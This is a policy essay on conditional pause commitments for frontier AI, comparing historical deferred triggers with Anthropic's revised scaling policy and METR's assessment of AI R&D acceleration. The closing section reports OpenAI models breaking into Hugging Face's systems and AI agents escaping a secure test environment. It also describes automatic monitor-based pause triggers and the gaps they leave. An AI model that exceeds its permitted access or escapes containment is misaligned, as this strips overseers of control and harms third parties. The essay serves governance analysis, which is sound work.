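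History also gives some reason for optimism. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the strongest versions of Collingridge's dilemma are wrong. Industrial democracies did clean up cars, though only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Those who want controls often lose at first, then win as the harm grows more visible and engineers show that the remedy is affordable. The article counts this as success only where the environment doesn't suffer a sudden collapse or permanent damage in the meantime. It also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, a description that fits general-purpose AI.

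The article describes nuclear power and civil aviation as success stories, partly because a small number of competent organisations run them and engineers build safety into equipment and daily routines. Frontier AI also depends on a few companies and very large sites. If the companies installed monitoring equipment and practised shutting down training before they needed to, the money spent would also be a sunk cost, but it would make a pause cheaper.

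A pause is also easier to accept when chips are due for replacement. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new ones, and before each purchase it hasn't yet spent most of the money. In the data-centre example, evidence of danger worth 30 was enough to stop an owner who hadn't yet paid, but far too little to stop one who had. A trigger that also blocks new chip orders would therefore meet less resistance than one that only shuts down chips already in use, provided the evidence arrives before the next order.

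## What happened to deferred triggers in other fields

Nobody knows how likely an AI developer is to pause when an alarm goes off, but governments have been promising for decades to cut, tax or ban something later. A conditional pause would be a deferred trigger, meaning a rule adopted today that imposes its main burden in the future, on a set date or when a condition is met. Lawmakers or regulators weakened or cancelled five of eleven well-known examples. Four took effect or stayed in force, though Congress later relaxed one of them, and two are hard to classify.

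### Bills that Congress kept postponing

In 1997 Congress set a target, called the Sustainable Growth Rate, for how much Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, spends on doctors. If spending exceeded the target, a formula would cut doctors' fees until spending returned to the target. Spending first exceeded the target in 2002, and Medicare cut fees by 4.8 percent, the only cut that took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015), Congress passed 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014 to override the formula, two of them for a single month.

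Each postponement made the next cut larger, because the formula had to recover all the past overspending. At first no cut could exceed 7 percent a year, but from 2006 Congress wrote its overrides so that when one ended, fees would drop immediately to the level the formula would have set without it. Doctors then faced cuts of 27.4 percent in January 2012 and 26.5 percent a year later. Congress had already refused to cut fees by 5 percent, so it was not going to make cuts this large.

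Repeal looked expensive because official forecasts had to assume that the cuts would happen. Most observers had long understood that they never would, according to Brookings' *Three cheers for logrolling* (2015). In July 2012 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that freezing fees would cost $273 billion over ten years. Seven months later it lowered the estimate to $138 billion, mainly because spending on doctors had slowed. Congress repealed the formula in April 2015, when a cut of 21.2 percent was due. The Senate vote was 92 to 8 (Backer, 2015, *Medicare legislation repeals flawed physician payment formula, avoids cuts*).

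The formula required cuts in every year from 2002 to 2015, but only one of the fourteen, or about 7 percent, took effect. A developer that acted on 7 percent of its alarms would be far below the roughly 26 percent needed to make waiting for the imperfect test worthwhile in the training example.

The "Cadillac" tax did even worse. It was a 40 percent tax on the cost of employer health plans above a threshold, meant to help pay for the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and discourage very generous plans. The first draft would have started the tax in 2013. Before passing the law, Congress raised the thresholds and moved the start to 2018, when Barack Obama, who signed the law, would already have left office. The Congressional Research Service's *The Excise Tax on High-Cost Employer-Sponsored Health Coverage* (2015) reports that expected revenue through 2019 fell from $201 billion in an early version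 to $32 billion in the final one.

Congress later delayed the Affordable Care Act's excise tax on high-cost health plans until 2020. In January 2018 it delayed the tax again, until 2022, which cost $14.8 billion in revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taxes and Fees Enacted as Part of the Affordable Care Act* (2018). It repealed the tax in December 2019. Employers, executives and trade unions had all opposed the tax, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Repealing the ACA’s Excise Taxes Benefits Middle- and Upper-Middle Income Households*, and official forecasters expected the repeal to cost the government $197 billion over ten years.

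The tax may still have had an effect, since some employers had already begun to offer less generous plans by 2015. The threat of a pause could likewise lead AI developers to invest in safeguards even if no government ever ordered one, but only while developers believe the threat.

### Deadlines for technology that did not exist

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90 percent by 1975, and set a strict limit on nitrogen oxides for 1976. Time called this an attempt to "legislate into being technology that did not exist". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant a one-year extension. Its head, William Ruckelshaus, did so in April 1973 and set interim limits for the extra year.

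Congress granted a further delay in 1974. A 1975 article in the Congressional Record gives 1977 as the new deadline for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, with the EPA about to decide whether to extend it to 1978. The EPA's timeline, *Milestones*, gives 1978, probably because it includes that extension. In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon deadline to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide deadlines to 1981. It also raised the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams a mile to 1 gram.

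New cars met the amended standards in 1981, so the promised cut in carbon monoxide came six years late, and a weaker limit on nitrogen oxides came five years late. But the pressure had already led carmakers to start fitting catalytic converters in 1975, the year of the original deadline. Lead ruins converters, so the cars needed unleaded petrol, which greatly reduced the lead in the air.

In 1990 California's Air Resources Board, which regulates air pollution, required that zero-emission cars make up 2 percent of the cars large manufacturers produced for sale in the state by 1998, rising to 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. In practice this meant battery cars, and batteries improved more slowly than the board expected, as Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) recounts.

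In 1996 the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 and kept the one for 2003. In return, seven carmakers signed contracts to put up to 3,750 advanced electric vehicles on the road. If they broke the contracts, they would owe heavy damages and the board could restore the 2 percent quota. In its announcement, *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*, the board assured Californians that the state would have more than 800,000 electric vehicles by 2010.

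The quota for 2003 didn't take effect as planned either. In 1998 the board let carmakers meet part of it with very clean cars that still had some emissions, and after further changes in 2001, only 2 of the 10 percentage points had to come from fully emission-free cars. A federal judge then blocked the 2001 version because of a lawsuit over its treatment of hybrids. In 2003 the board restarted the percentages from 2005 and added a compliance option under which carmakers could together build as few as 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008. According to the California Air Resources Board's *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004), the major manufacturers placed just over 4,000 battery cars in California between 1998 and 2003. The board still considered the programme a huge success because it had also encouraged hybrids and much cleaner petrol cars.

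### Automatic spending cuts

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a limit on the US federal deficit that fell from $171.9 billion in the 1986 budget year to zero in 1991. If officials forecast a deficit more than $10 billion above the limit, the president had to order a sequester, a set of nearly uniform cuts across the budget that exempted programmes such as Social Security.

This trigger fired three times. Keith (2004), in *Budget Sequesters*, traced what happened to each round of cuts. The $11.7 billion in cuts for 1986 took full effect. The $20 billion in cuts for 1988 lasted two months before a budget agreement replaced them. Congress reduced the cuts for 1990 from $16.1 billion to about $4.6 billion. The deficit exceeded its limit by an average of about $60 billion in those three years.

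The measurement was part of the problem. Officials compared the limit with a forecast made each August, so the government could pass the test by moving payments outside the measured period or selling assets, without changing its long-term budget. An AI developer that knows when its model will be tested, and on what, has similar opportunities.

The 1985 law gave the final say on the forecast to the Comptroller General, an official of Congress. In July 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that such an official could not compel the president to act. Congress fixed the law in 1987 by giving the decision to the president's budget director. It also moved the deadline for balancing the budget from 1991 to 1993.

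By autumn 1990 the forecast deficit for 1991 was $147.3 billion, against a revised limit of $64 billion under the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act. The act's automatic spending cuts, known as a sequester, would have reduced the defence programmes they covered by 34.7 percent and the others by 31.6 percent. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders agreed instead on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years, and replaced the deficit limits with controls on new spending and tax laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) quotes Phil Gramm, one of the act's three Senate sponsors, who said that the aim had never been to trigger a sequester but to "have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action". By that standard the act succeeded in 1990, because the threat of cuts led to a compromise, even though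 Congress abandoned the act's deficit targets.

Congress used this device again in August 2011. It asked a joint committee to find at least $1.5 trillion of savings over ten years, and set automatic cuts to begin in January 2013 unless a law based on the committee's work saved at least $1.2 trillion. No such law passed. Congress postponed the cuts by two months and reduced them by $24 billion, and they began in March 2013.

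The Budget Control Act's automatic spending cuts only partly lasted. Some of them worked by lowering the limits on the spending that Congress approves each year, and four later laws raised those limits again. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) lists the increases.

| Law | Budget year | Defence limit raised by | Other limit raised by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2014 | $22 billion | $22 billion |
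| 2013 | 2015 | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| 2015 | 2016 | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| 2015 | 2017 | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| 2018 | 2018 | $80 billion | $63 billion |
| 2018 | 2019 | $85 billion | $68 billion |
| 2019 | 2020 | $90 billion | $78 billion |
| 2019 | 2021 | $81 billion | $72 billion |

Each of the four laws also extended a separate set of automatic cuts, which applied to Medicare and other programmes that run without yearly approval. Those cuts were due to end in 2021, but by 2019 Congress had extended them to 2029, promising more restraint later while relaxing it in the present.

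### Restraints that lasted

In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level radioactive waste. Federal officials had promised a solution soon, but there was still none in September 2026, and the ban remained in force (Penn, 2026, *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*). The Supreme Court had upheld the ban as a way for the state to avoid economic uncertainty.

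The bar was easier to keep because it spared people who had already invested. The statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, exempts four named reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre. The California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020) shows that all four entered service between 1983 and 1986, well after the bar became law. The bar applied only to plants that were still being planned. The Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) says that the utility PG&E had hoped for a string of ten along the coast. American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades after the late 1970s, so the bar may have stopped few plants that would otherwise have been built.

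California's bar on new reactors may soon be tested. The state now aims to get all its electricity from clean sources by 2045, and in August 2026 its legislature ordered a study of advanced reactors as a step toward partly lifting the bar. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed the bill, according to Newsroom America (2026). Penn found that lawmakers had become much less worried about spent fuel, although nobody had solved the problem the bar was meant to address.

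The whaling moratorium has lasted almost as long. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body through which governments set catch limits, voted to reduce commercial catches to zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to review the decision by 1990 and consider new limits based on the science. The moratorium took effect on schedule, and the commission has never lifted it, partly because that would take a three-quarters majority. Norway, which had lodged a formal objection that exempted it from the ban, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan resumed in 2019 after leaving the commission.

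Scientific review made the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty limiting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, stricter. The treaty originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main group, the CFCs, by the end of the 1990s. It also required expert panels to report on the science and the available substitutes at least every four years from 1990. The members agreed in 1990 to end CFC use in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Chemical companies had also developed substitutes they could sell, and rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch.

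### Two unclear cases

The law of the sea has a trigger that works in the opposite direction. Companies need permission from the International Seabed Authority to mine the deep ocean floor beyond national waters. If the authority has not finished its rules for mining, a member state can demand that it do so within two years, under a provision diplomats call the two-year rule. If the authority misses that deadline, it must consider applications anyway. Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a mining company, made this demand in June 2021.

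The authority had not adopted rules when the deadline passed in July 2023. Its members declared that mining should not begin until the rules were ready, and no company had yet applied to mine, so the trigger had no immediate effect. Opponents of mining could treat that as a success, while Nauru could reasonably complain that the authority had missed a legally binding deadline.

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause was to last until the government adopted a policy for judging such work. The government exempted some projects from the pause, which it lifted in December 2017 when it adopted a review process. This is a good model for a pause with a stated end condition, except that the condition set no standard for the new policy. Critics thought the resulting reviews were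 too secretive to show whether risky experiments were getting proper scrutiny.

### Five questions

The table compares the cases. "Stop" means the restraint applies if nobody does anything further, and "go" means the restrained activity may proceed. The answers about investment are rough judgements.

| Case | If nobody acts | Easy to observe? | Who judges? | Who pays when it fires? | Invested meanwhile | Result |
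|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare fee cuts | Stop | Yes, by formula | Medicare officials | Doctors | Much | One cut, then repeal |
| Deficit limits, 1985 | Stop | Partly, by forecast | Budget officials | Most programmes | Much | Weakened, then replaced |
| "Cadillac" tax | Stop | Yes, a date | Nobody needs to | Employers, insurers, workers | Much | Never took effect |
| Car emissions, 1970 | Stop | Yes, a date and a test | EPA | Carmakers and buyers | Much | Late and partly weakened |
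| Zero-emission quota, 1990 | Stop | Yes, a date and a count | State regulator | Carmakers | Much, in petrol cars | Weakened repeatedly |
| Budget cuts, 2013 | Stop | Yes, a date and a sum | Budget officials | Most programmes | Much | Fired, then relaxed |
| California nuclear bar | Stop | Partly | Federal and state agencies | Would-be builders | Little | Still in force |
| Whaling moratorium | Stop | Partly | Member states | Whaling countries | Little, in a shrinking industry | Still in force, with exits |
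| Montreal Protocol | Stop at agreed limits | Yes, for production | Expert panels, then members | Chemical makers and users | Much, then in substitutes | Tightened |
| Seabed two-year rule | Go | Yes, a date | Member states | Those harmed by mining | Some, in exploration | Deadline passed |
| Gain-of-function pause | Stop | Yes, a new policy | Federal officials | Some virologists | Little | Lifted on its condition |

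Having restraint as the default doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. In ten of the eleven cases, the restraint would have applied if nobody had acted, including all five that officials weakened or cancelled. The Medicare cuts were about as automatic as a law can make them, yet Congress stopped them 17 times. Advocates of automatic triggers are right that a default helps, because somebody has to act to remove it, but it does little to stop people who are determined to do so.

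An easily observed condition doesn't seem to do much to keep a deferred trigger on schedule. The "Cadillac" tax, the car standards and the electric-car quota all had dates, which are easy to observe. The nuclear bar has a much vaguer condition, since people can argue about what counts as a demonstrated way to dispose of waste. That vagueness has probably helped it survive, because doubt about whether the condition has been met keeps an existing restraint in force. For a pause that hasn't started, the same doubt would allow development to continue, so a conditional pause needs a clear trigger more than the nuclear bar did.

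An explanation based on prior investment fits the results better. Officials mostly weakened restraints on activities that people already depended on, while the nuclear bar exempted existing plants and the whaling industry was already in decline. We would expect this pattern if sunk costs and lock-in matter. The Montreal Protocol is an exception, but the companies it restricted could earn money from the replacement.

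The explanation that best fits these cases is whether somebody with the power to block relief wanted the restraint to remain, which the five questions cover only indirectly. Nobody in Congress had much reason to fight for lower doctors' fees, as the 92 votes for repeal show, and both unions and employers opposed the "Cadillac" tax. By contrast, countries that oppose whaling hold far more than the quarter of votes they need to keep the moratorium. The 2013 cuts began because Democrats and Republicans couldn't agree on a replacement. They raised the limits once they could strike a bargain that gave each side more of what it wanted.

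The electric-car quota fits this explanation worst. The regulator wanted the quota, judged compliance itself and didn't need a legislative vote to keep it. It still voted unanimously to weaken the quota in 1996. Even with the regulator's support for the quota, carmakers didn't have a battery that buyers would accept, and their only other way to comply was to sell far fewer cars in California.

A regulator that supports a requirement and has full authority to enforce it may still relax it if compliance depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. This risk is lower at the start of a conditional pause, because a developer always knows how to stop training a model. It is higher while the pause continues if the developer can't resume without adequate safeguards, since perhaps nobody can build them yet. The longer they take to develop, the more the regulator will face the kind of pressure that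 California's did.

The deficit limits gave way in 1987 and 1990, even though many members of Congress wanted smaller deficits. Those members got a budget agreement in exchange. If supporters of an AI pause could block its cancellation, a government that wanted to cancel it might have to offer them something similar, such as strict limits on the next generation of models. If the company that pays for the pause also decides whether to cancel it, the company doesn't have to offer anyone anything.

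### How much eleven cases can show

These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often deferred triggers fail, because people write about public failures but rarely about rules that take effect on schedule. Suppose governments adopt 100 deferred triggers and 80 work. If every failure is written about but only one success in ten is, a researcher will find 20 failures and 8 successes, and conclude that 71 percent of triggers fail when the true figure is 20 percent.

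The cases aren't independent either. Eight are American, and five of those depended on Congress, which may be unusually willing to rewrite its promises. With only eleven cases, one can also find a feature that fits almost any pattern of results, especially after seeing them. The point about blocking power deserves some weight because there is an obvious reason for it to be true, but these cases alone could not establish it.

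The outcomes are also hard to judge. The car standards look like a failure if judged by their delay from 1975 to 1981, but a success if the cars of 1981 are compared with those of 1970. Nobody knows how clean cars would have become without the deadline, and some of the postponements were probably right.

### Revision or erosion

A regulator may be right to move a deadline after discovering that a technology isn't ready, just as a developer may be right to continue after a false alarm. These are justified revisions. A promise erodes when it weakens although nothing has changed except that it is closer to taking effect, or that the people it will burden have had longer to organise.

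The direction of later changes is some evidence of whether a deadline was an honest best guess. If it was, new information should lead to tightening it about as often as loosening it. California changed its electric-car quota in 1996, 1998, 2001 and 2003, and made it easier to meet each time. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all four loosening the quota would be one in 16. The chance of all 17 overrides of the Medicare cuts going the same way would be about one in 131,000.

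This test can't prove bad faith. People tend to underestimate how long inventions take, so a deadline set in good faith for a new battery will often slip more than once. One mistake in a formula can also cause a long run of postponements, as may have happened with Medicare. If so, the right response was to correct the formula instead of suspending it 17 times. The changes to the Montreal Protocol's date for CFCs also went in one direction, which suggests that its first limits were too weak.

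A delay is easier to defend if officials have learned something about the danger or the remedy. By 1975, according to the article in the Congressional Record, EPA research and studies by the National Academy of Sciences left little doubt that carmakers could meet the emission standards. Technical impossibility therefore couldn't justify further delay, though the agency also had to consider the public welfare. The case for postponing the electric-car quota was stronger because the batteries really did fall short.

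The "Cadillac" tax shows how the two can mix. In March 2015 forecasters sharply lowered their estimate of what it would raise, because health premiums were growing more slowly than they had expected. This new information weakened one reason for the tax, but it gave Congress no reason to delay the tax from 2018 to 2020, or from 2020 to 2022.

A review planned in advance is more reassuring than one that begins when compliance costs come due. When the California Air Resources Board adopted its quota in 1990, it also ordered a progress report by spring 1992 and at least every two years after that, according to a later board resolution. In 2003 it set up an independent panel of experts to advise it on the technology. Congress delayed the car standards in 1974 and 1977 at the industry's request. Carmakers knew more than anyone about what they could build, but they also stood to save money from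 a delay.

What stays in place during the delay also matters. Ruckelshaus set interim limits when he gave carmakers their extra year, and California's board obtained enforceable contracts in 1996, so the public kept part of what it had been promised. By contrast, the "Cadillac" tax had no interim version, and Medicare's overrides left doctors' fees level or raised them by up to 2.2 percent.

By these standards, the first extension for carmakers was mostly revision, and the 1996 change to the electric-car quota probably was too. The later delays for carmakers are harder to defend. The Medicare overrides were erosion, even though the rule may have deserved repeal from the start, because a bad rule can still be abandoned for bad reasons. After enough postponements, nobody can tell whether a better rule would have survived.

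Someone who wants to postpone an AI pause after its trigger has been met should therefore name a finding that wasn't available when the trigger was written, and have someone who won't profit from the delay confirm it. The developer should also accept a tighter limit in the meantime, such as a cap on the size of its next training run. If it has real evidence that the alarm was false, it would lose little by accepting this limit for a few weeks. If it refuses, it may still be right about the evidence, but outsiders couldn't distinguish its position from that of the carmakers in 1977.

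## What happened to pause triggers in AI, 2023 to 2026

AI companies stopped or delayed some of their training at least four times in 2026. No published promise clearly required them to, though OpenAI's case in August came close. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which had been the best known. Less than nine months later, it announced it had reached a version of the threshold at which that promise would have been hardest to keep.

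### The pledge before 2026

Anthropic's 2023 pledge depended on tests that the company ran itself, under a policy that its board could change. It also had an escape clause for an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, made that clause much wider. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the new clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

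The 2024 version also dropped the sixfold safety margin between the warning level of ability and the level considered dangerous. Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The company considered the risk from these lapses minimal. But the margin was meant to give it time to act on a warning, and in the area without purpose-designed tests it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

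The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), together with the GovAI analysis, shows how the terms for a pause changed.

| Version | Date | Main changes affecting a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind; sixfold margin |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | No fixed margin; six months between tests instead of three; wider escape clause |
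| 2.1 | March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance; two separate thresholds for AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pledge to pause regardless of rivals; one threshold for AI research |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Explicit freedom to pause in any circumstances |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | A separate trust can demand outside review of risk reports |
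| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research |

The pledge did have one clear success. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third tier of safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model would give little help to a novice building a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection for the model's weights. Anthropic had them ready, so it didn't have to pause. It acted without proof that the risk was high, and nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that it was.

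Days before the activation, however, Anthropic had changed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons danger came mainly from many people using an unguarded one. Anthropic may well be right, but when a company loosens a requirement just before it has to comply, outsiders can't tell whether the revision is justified or is the kind of erosion that weakened the Medicare formula.

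### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The policy's main argument was that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

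The other argument was that the pledge distorted the company's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so everyone involved had a reason to find that it hadn't. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

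Version 3.0 then removed that lower threshold, along with the duty to make an affirmative case that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The timing equally supports Anthropic's claim that the pressure was real and the suspicion that the company moved the trigger because a model was about to reach it.

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in 2025, led the rewrite. He said a voluntary pause had never been a core aim of such policies. In his view, their main use was to make companies work hard on safeguards, and he thought the pledge had done this for the third tier. The next tiers would have required protection against thieves backed by powerful states. He saw no way to achieve that within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by putting so much effort into security that the effect would be similar.

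He described a grey zone in which a company can't show that its model is safe but can't convince anyone else that it is dangerous. Anthropic had been in that zone since it activated the 2025 safeguards. He expected that if a company paused alone in the grey zone, others would think it was raising a false alarm. He didn't believe a policy like this would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own.

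The argument about distorted judgement has some merit. Suppose a company with a strict pledge acts on 90 percent of its alarms, but the cost of doing so puts so much pressure on its testers that they catch only 40 percent of dangerous models instead of 80 percent. It stops 36 percent of dangerous models. A company with a looser policy that acts on only half its alarms, but catches 80 percent of dangerous models, stops 40 percent. The looser policy does slightly better only because the example assumes that pressure halves the catch rate, and nobody has measured the real effect. A company that has dropped its pledge may also act on far fewer than half its alarms.

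Critics replied that people had relied on the pledge, in some cases when deciding where to work. Some said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them it bound the company. In the critics' view, the 2023 policy never specified when Anthropic would pause, because a pause depended on whether its leaders would still think it was a good idea. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and took much of the responsibility for the change himself. Some critics gave the company credit for announcing the change before it had to act, but thought the change would still make future agreements between developers harder.

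Williams and Freund of GovAI were negative at first but became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and considered it better to admit this than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow. Anthropic had also kept its existing protections and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. But they saw a drawback that Anthropic had left out of its argument. An actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies continuing would not have the same effect. Eleven other companies had by then adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried that some would copy the retreat without the new reporting.

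How much the public lost therefore depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its word. If the chance was already very low, the pledge protected few people and the rewrite mostly corrected a false belief. If the chance was even a little above the 26 percent needed in the training example, the public lost something valuable in the rewrite.

### What can still require a delay

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, in force since July, as its current policy. The policy contains two conditions under which the company must delay development. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

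The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It may resume earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic also commits to try to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but this commitment does not require a delay.

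Neither condition covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when the models are most likely to be dangerous. The old policy often wouldn't have required a pause there either, because its escape clause was wider. The biggest change is in what happens when nobody can tell whether rivals are careful. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all of Anthropic's close rivals are demonstrably careful, a 40 percent chance that at least one is demonstrably careless, and a 40 percent chance that nobody can tell. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a duty to pause unless it could point to a careless rival, so the duty would apply 60 percent of the time. Under the second condition of the new policy, it would apply 20 percent of the time.

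Anthropic also says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and since April its policy has stated that the company is free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. This is an option in the strict sense, a right with no obligation, so it gives everyone else very little to rely on.

If Anthropic decides to go ahead mainly because its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and the separate trust must both approve the risk report. This makes it harder to continue on those grounds, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own structure.

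### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at least twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

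Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI merely keeps overall progress steady. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI restores the old pace, then AI has doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would not count this, because the threshold is meant for runaway acceleration.

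In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

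In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic took almost four months to declare it, which is a long delay for a warning about accelerating progress.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's own 11-week study of the acceleration, which included interviews with about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included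 other companies' models. An automatic trigger set at twice the old pace would have fired under some of these analyses and not others.

Outsiders can't settle the matter by checking METR's data, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers speed up. This is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's conclusion, and METR saw the evidence only because Anthropic let it.

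Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and first said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic's report on its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model, dated a day earlier, said the company did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the report assessed one model and the amendment concerned the direction of the company's research. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the share sale may have done more than the safety policy to prompt a clear statement.

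The announcement did not require Anthropic to stop. At this threshold, the company plans to do ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its AI development, systematically check its models' behaviour, and have at least one outside expert review its risk reports. It recommends much more for the whole industry, including security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

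The policy in force a year earlier could have led to a very different result. The new threshold grew out of the higher of that policy's two thresholds. Karnofsky had thought that the security required at the higher threshold couldn't be achieved without something like a pause. The old policy applied to models, not forecasts, so it might not have required a stop on 10 November. But as soon as a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to pause, use its escape clause or change the policy. Anthropic changed the policy in February and so avoided making that choice with the evidence in front of it.

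### Training that companies did stop

The first pauses of 2026 followed accidents. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued.

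Besides the break-in, OpenAI was responding to tests indicating that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI's original framework had ruled out further development of a model whose risk stayed critical after safeguards. This is therefore the closest any company has come to pausing on a published trigger. However, the critical rating was only a possibility, and OpenAI's models had already attacked another company's systems.

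OpenAI also installed a more automatic trigger. Its new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and training pauses automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time, Fortune (2026) reported. This solves one of the problems with Anthropic's original schedule, in which a model could go months without a test. But the trigger depends on the monitor noticing what a model does, so it won't catch a dangerous ability that the model hasn't used.

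The improvements did not stop OpenAI's AI agents from escaping a secure test environment again. After disclosing the escape, the company paused training for a second time in late September, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported that the pause covered the company's latest models. A second escape so soon after the first shows that a two-week pause can end before the problem is solved.

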